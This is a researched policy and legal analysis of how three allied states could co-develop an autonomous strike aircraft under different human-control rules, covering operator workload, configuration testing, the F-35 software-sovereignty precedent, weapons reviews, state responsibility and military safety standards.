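Suppose 20 targets appear in 60 seconds and one operator needs 15 seconds to judge each. Under A's rule, an operator can judge four in the minute, so A needs five operators to judge all 20. With only one, the last decision comes after five minutes. The aircraft strikes nothing without approval in the meantime, but some of the targets will have driven away.

Five operators is also the bare minimum. The 20 decisions take 300 seconds, which is all the time five people have in a minute, so nobody can spend longer on a hard decision. If testers add two false targets to check whether the operators are paying attention, the work rises to 330 seconds and A needs a sixth operator. If A wants two people to agree on each strike, it needs ten operators.

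Under B's rule, the aircraft strikes all 20 unless the supervisor objects. One supervisor working at the same speed can examine four, and the aircraft strikes the other 16 without anyone having judged them. The supervisor could instead glance at all 20 for three seconds each, a fifth of the time a judgement takes.

| Rule | People | Targets examined for 15 seconds | Targets open to attack without that examination |
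|---|---|---|---|
| A: approval | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| A: approval | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| B: veto | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| B: veto | 5 | 20 | 0 |

Now suppose two of the 20 are ambulances, and B's supervisor picks four targets at random and judges them perfectly. The chance that the supervisor looks at neither ambulance is about 63 per cent. The chance of catching both is about 3 per cent, so at least one ambulance comes under attack in about 97 cases out of 100. Software that listed the targets with the lowest model confidence first would help if the model had low confidence in its classification of the ambulances, but it would leave them at the bottom of the list if the model had misclassified them with high confidence.

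A veto at this pace may still give the supervisor control over the engagement, but not over each strike. A supervisor who spots one ambulance can stop everything with a single command, which takes no longer for 20 targets than for one. That is useful, but it can't stop weapons that have already hit. B could give supervisors a real veto over each strike by limiting the aircraft to four strikes a minute per supervisor and holding each strike until the supervisor has had 15 seconds to examine it. B would then need as many people as A for the same rate of attack, and the two rules would differ only in what happens when the supervisor doesn't respond.

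A's rule can also become a formality. An American statement quoted in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) says that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little judgement, if any. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents in finance, saying that an agent is more autonomous than its configuration suggests if approvals are a formality. It proposes measuring how long approvals take, how often reviewers reject or edit proposals, and whether they notice deliberately wrong proposals, which testers plant and will block before they cause harm.

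The planted errors matter most. Richard and colleagues observe that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approving becomes routine, so a rate of 99 per cent could reflect either. A and B could run the same trial, planting ambulances among 20 targets presented in one minute and counting how many of those attacks their people stop. They would learn more about the two rules from this trial than from comparing the policies.

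People can also exercise their judgement earlier. Devitt's *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposed advance control directives, which set out bounded actions for an autonomous system to take in a range of situations. They are modelled on the instructions patients leave for their medical care. Hepworth and colleagues prefer a model closer to ordinary military command, in which the commander gives the machine an aim and limits. They argue that direct control depends on radio links that an enemy can disrupt, and that it loses the speed armies buy these machines for. In their fictional example, a commander sends a wounded soldier to surgery in an uncrewed vehicle and tells the vehicle to report back if a detour adds more than 5 per cent to the journey.

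C could adopt this approach, since a commander who sets the limits is involved. But a falling bomb can't stop and request instructions as the ambulance vehicle can, so C's limits would have to be good enough on their own, for example by allowing attacks only on air-defence radars in an area that C knows to be empty of civilians.

### Adopting the strictest rule for everyone

The partners could build A's rule into every aircraft. They would then have one configuration to test and one assurance case, and each could use the others' evidence. But B would need five operators instead of the one supervisor it had planned for, and enough radio capacity to send pictures to all five.

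However, only B's rule requires the aircraft to abort an approved strike if the link drops, so A isn't the strictest partner in every respect. To satisfy both, the engineers must require approval beforehand and a working veto until impact. The resulting aircraft is more restricted than either country asked for, and an enemy with a good jammer can stop all its attacks.

B's main objection is that it would help pay for an aircraft that can't do what B wants. B might well modify its own fleet after delivery. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* predicts something similar for computer security, where staff who had to approve every machine-speed action would in practice remove the requirement. The shared evidence, which was the reason for choosing a single rule, would then no longer cover B's modified aircraft. This option suits missions with few targets and a dependable link, but it probably wouldn't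 last if the aircraft were used to attack massed vehicles.

### National settings on a common core

In the second design, all three countries fly the same aircraft with the same software, but each loads its own settings file. One setting determines whether silence means hold or fire, another whether an approval survives a lost link, and others cover rules such as permitted target types. Ten settings with two options each give 1,024 configurations, and testing each for one day would take nearly three years.

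Engineers have a standard way to reduce the number of configurations they test. IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* describes covering arrays, which are sets of tests in which every combination of values for any two settings, or any three, appears at least once. For ten on/off settings, six configurations are enough to cover every pair. All ten settings are off in the first configuration, and each is on in exactly three of the other five. There are ten ways to choose three configurations from five, so each setting gets a different set of three. Any two settings are both off in the first configuration and both on in at least one other, because two sets of three chosen from five must overlap. Since no two sets are the same, each setting is also on in some configuration where the other is off.

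Six test configurations can't cover every combination of three settings, because each group of three has eight combinations. SBA Research (2019) counts 120 groups of three among ten settings, with 960 combinations in total. Six configurations can cover at most 720 of them, so at least 240 go untested. Thirteen configurations can cover all 960.

A fault can occur only when three settings are all on. Suppose one setting keeps approvals valid after the link drops, another makes the aircraft renumber its targets by distance, and a third imposes radio silence during the approach. An operator approves target 7. The aircraft moves, target 7 becomes a different vehicle, and radio silence prevents the ground station from correcting the number.

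This method has a good record in ordinary software. IEEE cites studies from 1999 to 2004 by the US standards institute, NIST, which found that interactions among at most three parameters trigger most faults. According to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, three-way tests detected roughly 90 per cent of the bugs in four studies. But a trained model can vary in more ways than a two-position switch, and Richard and colleagues warn that compact test sets become harder to construct as the number of interacting factors grows. Each configuration would also need enough trials to support a statistical claim, so testing 13 configurations would take far more than 13 flights.

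A, B and C need only three of the 1,024 configurations, one each. They could test those three thoroughly and make the aircraft reject any other configuration file. The large number of configurations becomes a problem only if commanders may change settings individually, as they will want to when a mission changes. The programme should therefore limit the number of settings and let countries choose among tested configurations.

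Each country's approval also has to cover the settings file. In *Policy Cards*, Mavračić (2025) proposes files of machine-readable rules for AI agents and points out that two agents with the same model and different files will behave differently. A's main objection to the whole design is that its aircraft would contain B's firing mode, which one wrong file would turn on.

### The F-35 dispute over software and national control

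F-35 partners had a related argument in 2006 about who would control the jet's software. That March, Paul Drayson, Britain's defence procurement minister, went to Washington and threatened to cancel a $21 billion order unless Britain got full access to the computer code. The Washington Times (2006) described the underlying fear that the aircraft would stay under American control and could be "switched off" without warning. Australian and British officials told Congress that they would not join the next phase without guaranteed access to the technology needed to operate and sustain their jets, according to FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum*. Britain also had practical reasons. Defense Industry Daily's *ITAR Fallout* explained that an owner needs the source code to fix many flaws and may need it to add new weapons.

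Later that year the two governments issued a joint statement that Britain would keep "operational sovereignty" over its jets. American export controls still applied. FlightGlobal's *UK offered operational sovereignty* reported that the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, would probably still need licences to transfer technology to Britain, although an agreement between governments should guarantee approval.

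Drayson signed the agreement for the next phase on 12 December 2006, saying he had received "the necessary assurances", FlightGlobal reported. The UK Ministry of Defence defined operational sovereignty as control over the essential aspects of the aircraft, so that Britain could choose when to operate it throughout its life, according to FlightGlobal's *Breakthrough as UK signs technology transfer deal*.

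That definition does not mention source code. In November 2009 the Pentagon announced that it would not release the code to any partner. Instead, a reprogramming facility would develop the software and distribute upgrades. Britain replied that it had the data it needed at that stage and was confident of receiving more. In 2010 the House of Commons Defence Committee noted that technology-transfer issues still appeared unresolved.

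The partners did gain the ability to program their own mission data. King, in *Canada raises flag joining international reprogramming lab team*, describes this data as the information that lets the aircraft and its crew sense, identify, locate and counter threats in the electromagnetic spectrum. The British officer commanding the laboratory told the RAF that the aircraft cannot make sense of what its sensors collect without it.

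Australia and Britain opened their joint F-35 laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in February 2020 and split the cost equally. AIN's *UK Australia F-35 Software Lab Opens* (2020) and King report that Canada was a founding member, left when it reconsidered its fighter plans, and later rejoined. Staff compile a file about the threats and other equipment in an area, and crews load it from a portable hard drive before a flight, according to The Diplomat's *Australia and UK Open F-35 Reprogramming Laboratory in US* (2020). The laboratory also verifies and validates the files, so each country can quickly reprogram its jets for what Jennings (2023) calls "sovereign missions". Janes reports that the British and Australian teams have since become separate but linked squadrons.

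The RAF says the laboratory took more than ten years to create, and this independence is still incomplete. The laboratory stands on an American base, and the American manufacturer is expanding it under a contract worth up to $213.3 million, which includes a new production and test line, according to Shephard Media's *Lockheed Martin to add new F-35 Mission Data Load production line*.

The F-35 partners thus control much of what their aircraft can recognise without controlling the recognition code. A, B and C could do the same by keeping the common software fixed, putting national differences in a separate data file, and giving each country the staff and equipment to test its own file before use. A list of permitted target types or no-strike areas would work well in such a file because an official can read it and see what has changed.

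Staff can add a radar to a threat library without changing the other entries. But when B retrains the recognition model on pictures of a new tank, the training adjusts numbers that the model also uses for every other vehicle, so it may get better at recognizing tanks and worse at recognizing ambulances. Nobody can detect this by reading the model file, so B has to test the whole model again, including on targets whose recognition it never meant to change.

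Source code would also help less than it would have helped Britain in 2006, because the program that runs a neural network can be identical before and after the network learns something wrong. To fix a fault on its own, B would need the trained model, the training data, the equipment to retrain the model and a good set of test images. "Access to the software" in a founding agreement may give B only the trained model. A safer arrangement is to freeze the shared model, confine national settings to the readable file, and treat any nationally retrained model as a new configuration.

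### Keeping target selection and weapon release national

The partners could also leave the critical functions out of the joint programme. They would build the airframe, engine, navigation, sensors and radio links together, and each country would add its own module to select targets and release weapons. A's module would have no automatic mode for anyone to unlock. C could join now and choose its form of human control later. Each country could keep its targeting methods secret from the others.

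The partners would pay for three modules, three rounds of integration and three sets of weapons trials. A small country might not manage this, and would then have to buy a partner's module and accept the human-control rule built into it. The partners would also share much less evidence, since the joint trials would cover the parts of the aircraft they disagreed about least.

The strongest argument against this design is that errors in the shared parts can affect each country's module. A's module can choose only among the objects that the shared sensors detect. If the shared software merges an ambulance and a nearby truck into one track, A's operator will see one target and may approve it. Separate tests may miss this because, as Richard and colleagues explain, a component's test results are a guide to its behaviour in the assembled system only if it receives the kind of input that the testers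 supplied. Each country would have to test its module with the real shared sensors, and test it again whenever a partner changed them.

### One design with national caveats

The cheapest design to build is one version of the aircraft with all the modes, and each country restricts its use through orders. Country A tells its crews to use only the approval mode, and Country C forbids flights over towns. A government can change its limits by issuing an order instead of commissioning new software.

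The burden falls on commanders and crews, who have to know the limits, train for them and plan around the other countries' limits. Nothing in the aircraft prevents a breach, so a tired operator can choose the wrong mode, or a coalition planner can send A's aircraft on a mission designed for B's. A's safety claim that the aircraft releases no weapon without approval would depend on people following an order under pressure, and A's approving authority would have to decide whether to trust that as much as a lock built into the aircraft.

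The invented partners should probably combine these designs. They could build an approval gate into every aircraft, offer three tested sets of settings, and have A's aircraft accept only A's set. Caveats in orders would cover whatever changes between operations, such as where the aircraft may fly and whose requests it may answer. B would keep its veto mode, but its supervisors would need a limit on the rate of fire. If A cannot accept having the automatic mode in its aircraft, even locked, it needs a separate national module and should expect to pay for it.

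### Enforcing caveats in software

Several recent proposals would have software apply a country's limits instead of relying on crews to remember them. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) present the most developed proposal for coalitions in *Law at the Speed of AI*. Each country registers its own systems and writes its rules of engagement and mission plans partly as clauses that a computer can execute. A program attached to each system, which they call a legal interlock, checks an action before it happens and can allow it, deny it, refer it to a named person or forward it to the country's control server.

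Two allied states, A and B, sign a contract that records the caveats of both. Each runs its own servers, and both states' checking programs apply the same version of the clauses. If A has a caveat against striking on B's instructions and B's headquarters asks A's aircraft to strike a convoy, B's program should block the request. If B's program sends it anyway, A's program should reject it.

The two sides' records are compared only after the action, so the partners would not discover until then that B's program was running an old version of the clauses or had reached a different verdict. They might still reverse a commercial payment at that point, but they could not reverse an attack, which A would have carried out relying on its own program alone. Blycha and colleagues offer a stronger arrangement for chosen classes of attack, in which several separately run checking programs, such as a commander's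 and a legal officer's, must each allow the action. Partners could require one program from each country, but then either country could block the other, and a lost link would block both.

When the link fails, the aircraft applies clauses that its crew loaded before launch. These clauses are in effect C's advance limits written as code. They set the area, the period and the types of target, and the aircraft has no authority to act outside those limits. A recall takes effect only when the aircraft receives it.

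The software wouldn't reduce the load on operators who face 20 targets in a minute. If too many decisions reach a person, the scheme can restrict what the system may do, so that the aircraft attacks less. It can also require a second approver, but then the country has to find more people. Blycha and colleagues accept that their design doesn't cover the quality of a person's judgement. Their worked military example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. They leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper and list empirical validation as an open question, so no partner could yet cite the scheme as proven protection.

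Other proposals share the difficulty of translating a ministry's rules into a form a computer can apply. Mavračić's rule files label each action as allowed, denied or needing escalation, and a program checks that every file is complete and its dates are in order. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a separate enforcer that keeps a robot within formally specified rules. Neither method can establish that a rule means what the ministry intended. For example, the checkpoint rule set forbids lethal force "unless hostile intent is confirmed by sensor evidence". A computer can apply that only after somebody has decided which sensor readings confirm intent, and A and B might decide differently.

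Using a language model to translate national rules into code could make this worse. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) warns that such models may oversimplify policy guidelines, or omit or change key terms. If a model condensed A's "approve each strike" to "human oversight of strikes", B's veto would pass the check.

The clauses also go out of date when the coalition changes. Richard and colleagues describe a country joining a shared coalition network with its own system, rules of engagement and chain of approval. The certified list of connections is then wrong, and no national authority has had a say in the change. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their clauses do not restrict anything they omit. If a fourth country's headquarters joined the network and ordered a strike, A's caveat against B's instructions would not stop A's aircraft from obeying. A would instead need a clause that names the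 headquarters whose orders its aircraft may accept and excludes all others.

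## Legal review and responsibility when several states build one weapon

Locks and settings files can keep A's crews from using B's firing mode. A's lawyers still have to decide whether A may lawfully use the aircraft at all, and whether A would be legally responsible for what B does with a recognition model that A supplied. They address the first question in a weapons review before the aircraft enters service. The second falls under the law of state responsibility, which is usually applied after B's strikes have killed people.

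### What a weapons review asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state party to determine whether using a new weapon would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other international law that applies to that state. The Protocol is a 1977 treaty that added rules on the conduct of war to the Geneva Conventions. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026), reviewers first ask whether any rule specifically bans or restricts the weapon. If none does, they turn to general rules, such as the ban on attacks that are not directed at a military target. They judge the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse.

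According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, American reviewers ask whether the weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate and whether it falls into a prohibited category. An aircraft that recognises vehicles well in open country but badly in towns would probably pass all three tests. Much then depends on the restrictions on use that the lawyers consider next, and on the training or rules of engagement they recommend.

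Such conditions matter a great deal for AI. Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. A reviewer could approve the vehicle and give commanders a checklist of the conditions. For the shared aircraft, each condition should also become a limit in the operating envelope, or the engineers and lawyers will have approved the aircraft for different conditions.

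More than 170 states are party to the Protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews. The United States and Israel never joined but review their weapons anyway. The United States does so as a matter of policy and says it does not regard Article 36 as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. According to the ICRC, the duty arguably falls on every state, because states may not use illegal weapons and so must find out whether their new ones are legal.

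Buchan takes a middle position, arguing that the general duty to ensure respect for the law of armed conflict requires a review before fielding but is narrower than Article 36. Article 36 applies as soon as a state starts to study a weapon and covers all of the state's international obligations. In a joint programme, a party to the Protocol would therefore have to start its review at the concept stage, while a non-party could wait until the aircraft was nearly finished and changes were expensive.

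### Why partners can disagree about the same aircraft

One partner state cannot simply adopt another's legal review. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) says that Britain conducts its own review even of equipment that an ally has already reviewed and put into service. The ministry explains that states have different obligations and interpret or implement the same obligation differently. It was writing about purchases, but its reasons apply just as well to a partner that helped with the design.

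Suppose A and C are parties to the Protocol and B is not. B's lawyers would check the aircraft against customary law and B's own treaties, and might never consider a rule that exists only in the Protocol. If A is also a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, its lawyers may have to consider whether using an aircraft to film a whole city for weeks violates the right to privacy. Buchan points to a strict eight-part test that the European Court of Human Rights applies to mass surveillance.

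States also disagree about what needs a review. Britain reviews data links, target-acquisition equipment and software that processes target data. According to Buchan, the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, and the U.S. Department of Defense has confirmed that its policy does not specifically require reviews of new "methods of warfare" (ways of fighting). Both countries would probably count a recognition model on board the aircraft as part of the weapon. If the engineers moved it to a ground server that only suggested targets, Britain would still review it, but the United States might not. Buchan thinks such software needs a review even when people make the final decision, and cites Lavender and Gospel, which Israel used to identify people and buildings in Gaza as possible targets.

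Partners who agree on all the law can still reach different legal conclusions about a weapon if they plan to use it differently. Suppose the aircraft's model mistakes 2 per cent of civilian lorries for military ones. A plans to fly over empty country where ten civilian lorries pass in a day, so it should expect one false target every five days. B plans to fly near towns where 1,000 pass in a day, so it should expect 20 false targets a day. The same test report could reasonably lead A's lawyers to approve the aircraft and B's lawyers to forbid its use near towns.

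Lawyers also disagree about what the Protocol's Martens Clause requires. The clause protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty rule covers the case. Some lawyers treat the clause as a separate standard that every new weapon must meet, and a weapon that selects human targets by itself might well fail it. Buchan regards the clause only as an aid to interpreting other rules, and the United States has denied that it prohibits any particular weapon.

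Governments usually keep their legal reviews secret, so partners may never find out where they disagreed. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that no international body oversees the reviews and that no established standards govern how states conduct them. Partners can still share the evidence. British reviewers require all relevant documents, including results of live firing and computer modelling. They examine a project when the ministry commits money to developing a capability, when it commits fully to buying the equipment, and when the equipment enters service. A programme agreement should therefore give each country's reviewing lawyers access to the test data and allow time for their reviews in its schedule. Otherwise, one country's lawyers may reject the design only at the end, after the other partners have paid for it.

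### What happens to the review when the model changes

Britain conducts a further review after any change in a system's use or capability. Buchan would require one only after a material change, and rejects the Australian policy of reviewing autonomous weapons throughout their lives. Under Buchan's standard, software that defends a country's networks would need a new review if programmers modified it to pursue attackers into their own networks, but a drone would not need one if engineers made it lighter to save fuel.

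A retrained recognition model is hard to classify under the materiality rule. It has the same function as before but may make different errors, so nobody can tell whether the change is material without testing the new version, and that testing is a large part of the work the rule was supposed to save. The partners could agree in advance on error limits for ambulances, buses and civilian lorries. An update that met all the limits would get a short legal check, and one that missed any of them would get a full review.

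Frequent updates take longer to clear when three states must review them. British lawyers can give urgent advice orally and write it up later, and the Lieber Institute's *Unleashing Drone Dominance* argues that American reviews must change to keep pace with the Pentagon's faster drone purchases since July 2025. But if state A's lawyers take a day to clear an update and state C's take a month, the partners must either wait for C or fly different versions, which would reduce the evidence they share.

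An aircraft that learns during missions is harder to review, because a week later its model is no longer the one the lawyers approved. They could review it again after every flight, but they would discover an unlawful change only after the aircraft had flown with it. The GGE on LAWS's draft of December 2025 partly addresses this. It would have states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. But a model could learn to classify more kinds of lorry as "military vehicle" without any change to the parameter "attack military vehicles". It would be safer to freeze the model in flight, collect the data, and retrain and review the model on the ground.

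Buchan argues that a state must also review a weapon again when its international obligations change. If A joined a future treaty on autonomous weapons and B did not, A would have to review the aircraft again, even if nobody had altered it.

### Whether A answers for B's strike

Suppose state A supplied the recognition model and state B's aircraft destroys an ambulance. The usual starting point for assigning responsibility is the articles on state responsibility from the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, though the UN General Assembly took note of them.

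Under the articles, each state answers for its own conduct. B's crew are part of B's armed forces, so the strike is B's act even if they disobeyed orders. A did not fire, and can be responsible only for helping. Article 16 covers aid or assistance to another state, and on the Commission's own reading A would be responsible only if all of the following were true:

1. B's strike violated an international obligation of B's.
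2. A's help contributed significantly to the strike, though it need not have been essential.
3. A knew the circumstances that made the strike unlawful.
4. A gave the help in order to facilitate the unlawful act.
5. The strike would also have been unlawful if A had carried it out.

Civilian deaths alone do not establish a violation. If B took every feasible precaution and reasonably believed that the ambulance was a military truck, B may have broken no rule, and A would then not have assisted a wrongful act. In 1986 Libya held Britain partly responsible for an American air raid on Tripoli because some of the aircraft had flown from British bases. Britain replied that the raid was lawful self-defence. If that was right, Britain's help was also lawful, however much it contributed to the raid.

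This requirement can protect a state that hides a defect from its partner. Suppose A knew the model confused ambulances with trucks and hid this from B. B might have committed no wrongful act because it had no reason to suspect a fault, and Article 16 would then not apply to A either. A could still have violated a duty of its own, since the articles leave other grounds of responsibility open. But the duty to ensure respect for the law of armed conflict, as Buchan describes it, concerns a state's own forces and people on its territory or under its jurisdiction, which does not obviously include B's forces. The partners should therefore write a duty to disclose known defects into their agreement.

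The model's contribution is easy to show if its error put the ambulance on the target list, but A's knowledge is harder to show. According to the Commission's commentary, a state giving aid does not normally assume the risk that the recipient will misuse it. When A delivers the model, possibly years before the strike, it knows only that any weapon can kill civilians, which isn't enough. But if B's recordings show that its supervisors have let three ambulances be hit through carelessness, and A keeps supplying updates for the same kind of mission, A can no longer plead ignorance. A's lawyers might still argue that it knew nothing about the fourth ambulance in particular, and Article 16 does not specify how much detail a state must know.

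Lawyers could also dispute whether A's purpose matters. The text of Article 16 mentions only knowledge, while the commentary adds that the assisting state must have intended to facilitate the wrongful conduct. If the commentary is right, A will almost always escape responsibility, because it wanted B to hit tanks. If knowledge is enough, A could become responsible simply by continuing to assist B as before, and a cautious ministry should plan for that possibility.

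The last condition is usually easy to meet for attacks on ambulances, because the law of armed conflict forbids both A and B from carrying them out. It would not be met if B had violated a treaty that A never joined.

Even if all five conditions were met, A would be responsible for its assistance, not for the strike itself. The difference may be small in practice if the strike could not have happened without A's model, because the Commission accepts that the injury may then be attributable to both states. If B would clearly have attacked anyway, A does not have to compensate the victims for the attack itself. Under Article 17, A would be responsible for the whole strike if it had directed and controlled B in carrying it out, but designing a model involves far less than direction and control.

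### When several states are responsible for one act

Article 47 provides that when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, an injured state may hold each of them responsible. It doesn't create new responsibility. Building an aircraft together is not normally a wrongful act, so co-development alone would not bring A, B and C under Article 47. A combined strike might, because if A's officer approved the ambulance as a target from a shared ground station and B's aircraft then fired, a court could treat the attack as the act of both states.

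A partner in a combined strike could be the only one sued over it. This happened to Australia, which had administered the Pacific island of Nauru together with Britain and New Zealand. Nauru sued Australia alone over its phosphate lands, and the International Court of Justice allowed the case to proceed without deciding whether Australia would owe all of the compensation or only a share. Australia settled, and the other two governments agreed to contribute. An injured state can't collect more than its loss, but how the partners divide the compensation depends on their own agreement.

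States can also cause the same damage through separate wrongs. In the Corfu Channel case, British warships struck mines that Yugoslavia had apparently laid in Albanian waters. The court held Albania responsible because it knew or should have known about the mines and did not warn the ships. Nobody suggested that Yugoslavia's part reduced Albania's responsibility. The court's test is stricter on a state than Article 16 because "should have known" can be enough. It could apply to a partner that stayed silent about a faulty model, but only if that partner had a legal duty to warn.

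A might never face a judgment, because the International Court of Justice will not decide whether one state is responsible if it would first have to rule on the conduct of another state that has not consented to the case. A's responsibility for assistance depends on B's violation, so B could block the case against A by withholding its consent.

### The precedent of cluster munitions

Article 16 does not cover cases where partners are bound by different prohibitions. If A has joined a ban and B has not, B does nothing wrong by using the banned weapon, so A's help is not complicity. A treaty can close this gap by banning assistance directly, as the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions does. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over an area, many of which do not explode until a civilian disturbs them. Under the text in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention on Cluster Munitions*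 (2011), parties promise never to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer them, or to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone else to do so.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions' ban on assistance worried states that expected to fight beside allies outside the convention, as the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Interoperability and the Prohibition on Assistance* (2011) records. At the final stage, negotiators added Article 21, which allows member states to take part in military operations with non-members. Human Rights Watch counted six other weapons treaties that ban assistance, none of which has such a clause.

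Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions allows parties to engage in "military cooperation and operations" with non-parties that might do what the convention forbids. It does not allow a party to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions, or to use them itself. A party also may not expressly request their use when it alone controls the choice of munitions. Parties must encourage other states to join the convention and try to discourage them from using cluster munitions.

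States disagree about whether parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions may give help that goes beyond taking part in a joint operation but stops short of using the weapon, such as refuelling an ally's bomber that carries cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch (2010) argued that parties may join an operation only if they do not assist with a banned act, since the convention aims to end the suffering "for all time". Britain rejects this reading. When a member of the House of Lords raised it with a minister in June 2025, the minister was satisfied that Britain's position was sound (Hansard, *Cluster Munitions Convention*, 2025). Britain's implementing law makes the banned acts crimes but gives a defence to people in joint operations with states that are not parties.

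The dispute even affected the parties' joint statements. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that before a review conference in 2021, a few parties opposed a declaration condemning all use of cluster munitions, arguing that it was incompatible with Article 21.

Britain has the better argument on the wording. The permission applies "notwithstanding" the whole of Article 1, including its ban on assistance, and the list of acts that remain forbidden omits assistance. But if Britain's reading is correct, the ban on assistance would largely cease to apply in joint operations, where a party is most likely to be asked for help.

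### Where the precedent fails for jointly built AI

Article 21 covers allies fighting together but not building a weapon together, because even on Britain's reading a party may not develop or produce the weapon. If A's law banned automatic firing on the same terms, A's aircraft could fly beside B's, but A's engineers could not work on B's automatic firing mode.

It would also be hard to tell when A's engineers were working on the veto mode. The convention defines a cluster munition by physical features, including explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms, so an inspector can take one apart and check. But A's aircraft and B's may differ only in a settings file. When A's engineers train the model to recognise lorries better, they improve B's veto mode as much as A's approval mode. A rule against "developing" the veto mode could therefore be read as prohibiting nearly all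 of A's work on the model, or almost none of it.

The rule about requests also fits badly. Someone has to choose a cluster bomb, so a party can avoid asking for one. But A's troops under fire would ask B for air support, and B's supervisor would choose the firing mode. Since the troops would not have asked for either a veto-mode strike or an individually approved one, Article 21 would allow their request.

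The UN talks have not produced a treaty on autonomous weapons that could exempt State A's officials when they work with State B. State A's ban on strikes without individual approval is its own law, so its parliament would have to write the exemption.

### When B does what A's law forbids

One night B flies in veto mode and its aircraft strikes 20 vehicles in a minute, all of them military. B has violated no international obligation, so A is not responsible under Article 16. If A's own law makes it a crime to assist a strike that no person has approved, however, A's engineers could still be prosecuted for last week's model update. A should settle this before it signs the founding agreement, either with a legal defence like Britain's or by keeping its staff away from veto mode. C has no ban on supervised strikes, but its lawyers might ask whether a supervisor who had time to examine only four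 of the targets was involved in the other 16 strikes at all.

The next night, the weapon hits two ambulances while in the same mode. Suppose that B could have limited the rate of fire but chose not to, and that this violated its duty to take precautions. A supplied the model before any such incident and did not know that B would use it this way, so A is probably still not responsible.

Then B sends A the recordings and asks for an update that lets the aircraft engage 30 targets a minute. If A agrees and B changes nothing else, A knowingly contributes to the conditions in which the ambulances were hit. If A sends only a correction that makes the model better at recognising ambulances, it is much harder to argue that A is helping B to attack ambulances.

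A's lawyers might notice that A's knowledge comes from the recordings, and advise the ministry not to ask for them. That would harm safety, because A's engineers need the recordings to find the fault. A would do better to insist on receiving them and on a right to withhold updates for the veto mode until B limits its rate of fire.

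## What counts as proof, and when test results carry over to a partner

B's recordings would help A's engineers find the fault in the recognition model. Whether they would also count as proof that the aircraft is safe or unsafe depends on whose rules the partners follow. American programmes rate each hazard in a table and do the work required for that rating. British programmes have to argue that the system is safe enough and that nobody could reasonably make it safer. Partners who want to pay for only one set of trials need results that count as proof under both approaches. They also need a reason to believe that A's results from its own range also hold for B's aircraft over B's territory.

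### How the American standard rates risk

The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (Department of Defense, *System Safety*, 2012), sorts accidents into four categories of severity. The mildest covers injuries that cause no lost working days and losses below $100,000. The most severe, "catastrophic", covers any death and any loss of $10 million or more. Engineers then rate the accident's likelihood, from "frequent" to "improbable", and a matrix turns the two ratings into a risk level. An accident that could kill someone is a High risk if it is likely to happen at some time in an aircraft's life, a Serious risk if it is unlikely but possible, and a Medium risk if it is so unlikely that the programme can assume it will never happen. The risk falls below Medium only if the hazard is removed.

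The Pentagon has amended this edition once, in September 2023, so that safety reviews of future weapons include objectives on reducing civilian harm. That change matters for the invented aircraft, whose worst possible error is killing civilians. A standards catalogue lists the amended text, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), as current, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited the E edition in a May 2026 safety supplement. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that the Air Force would prepare an F edition if the Pentagon decided to keep and revise it. A founding agreement should therefore name both the edition and the amendment.

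The matrix suits a fuel valve, because engineers have records of how often valves fail. According to the standard, nobody can estimate the failure rate of a new piece of software from historical data in the same way. Engineers therefore look at how much control the software has:

- Category 1 software controls dangerous equipment, and nobody can reliably detect an error and step in.
- Category 2 software also has control, but there is time for an independent safeguard to step in.
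- Category 3 software needs a person or another system to complete its command, and has several independent safeguards behind it.
- Category 4 software only supplies information for decisions, and no operator has to act on it to avoid an accident.
- Category 5 software has no effect on safety.

The control category and the severity together determine the minimum amount of analysis and testing.

### One function under both approaches

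A mistake by the function that labels vehicles as military and passes them on as targets could kill an ambulance crew, so its severity is catastrophic in all three countries. The control category depends on how each country uses the aircraft.

| Use of the aircraft | Likely control category | Minimum work for a catastrophic hazard |
|---|---|---|
| A: approval of each strike, with an independent check on the target | 3 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing |
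| B: veto, with a limit of four strikes a minute | 2 | The same, plus analysis of the code |
| B: veto, with 20 targets in a minute | 1 | The same, plus analysis of the code |
| C: limits set before launch, nobody watching | 1 | The same, plus analysis of the code |

A gets the lower rating only if its operators have another source of information, such as a separate map of hospitals and ambulance routes. If they see only the model's label and picture, an evaluator could reasonably put A's aircraft in category 2, and A would have to do the same work as B.

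The extra work adds little here anyway, because it consists of analysing the code, which does not reveal what a neural network has learned. The 2012 standard therefore barely distinguishes an aircraft that waits for a person from one that strikes 16 targets nobody has examined. The difference has to come from the "in-depth" testing, whose content the standard leaves largely to the programme.

Programmes may skip required work, but if B's engineers skip the code analysis, for example, the software's contribution to risk must be recorded as High. The programme manager must then either pay for the analysis or ask the proper authority to accept a High risk, and the users' representative has to agree before the risk is accepted.

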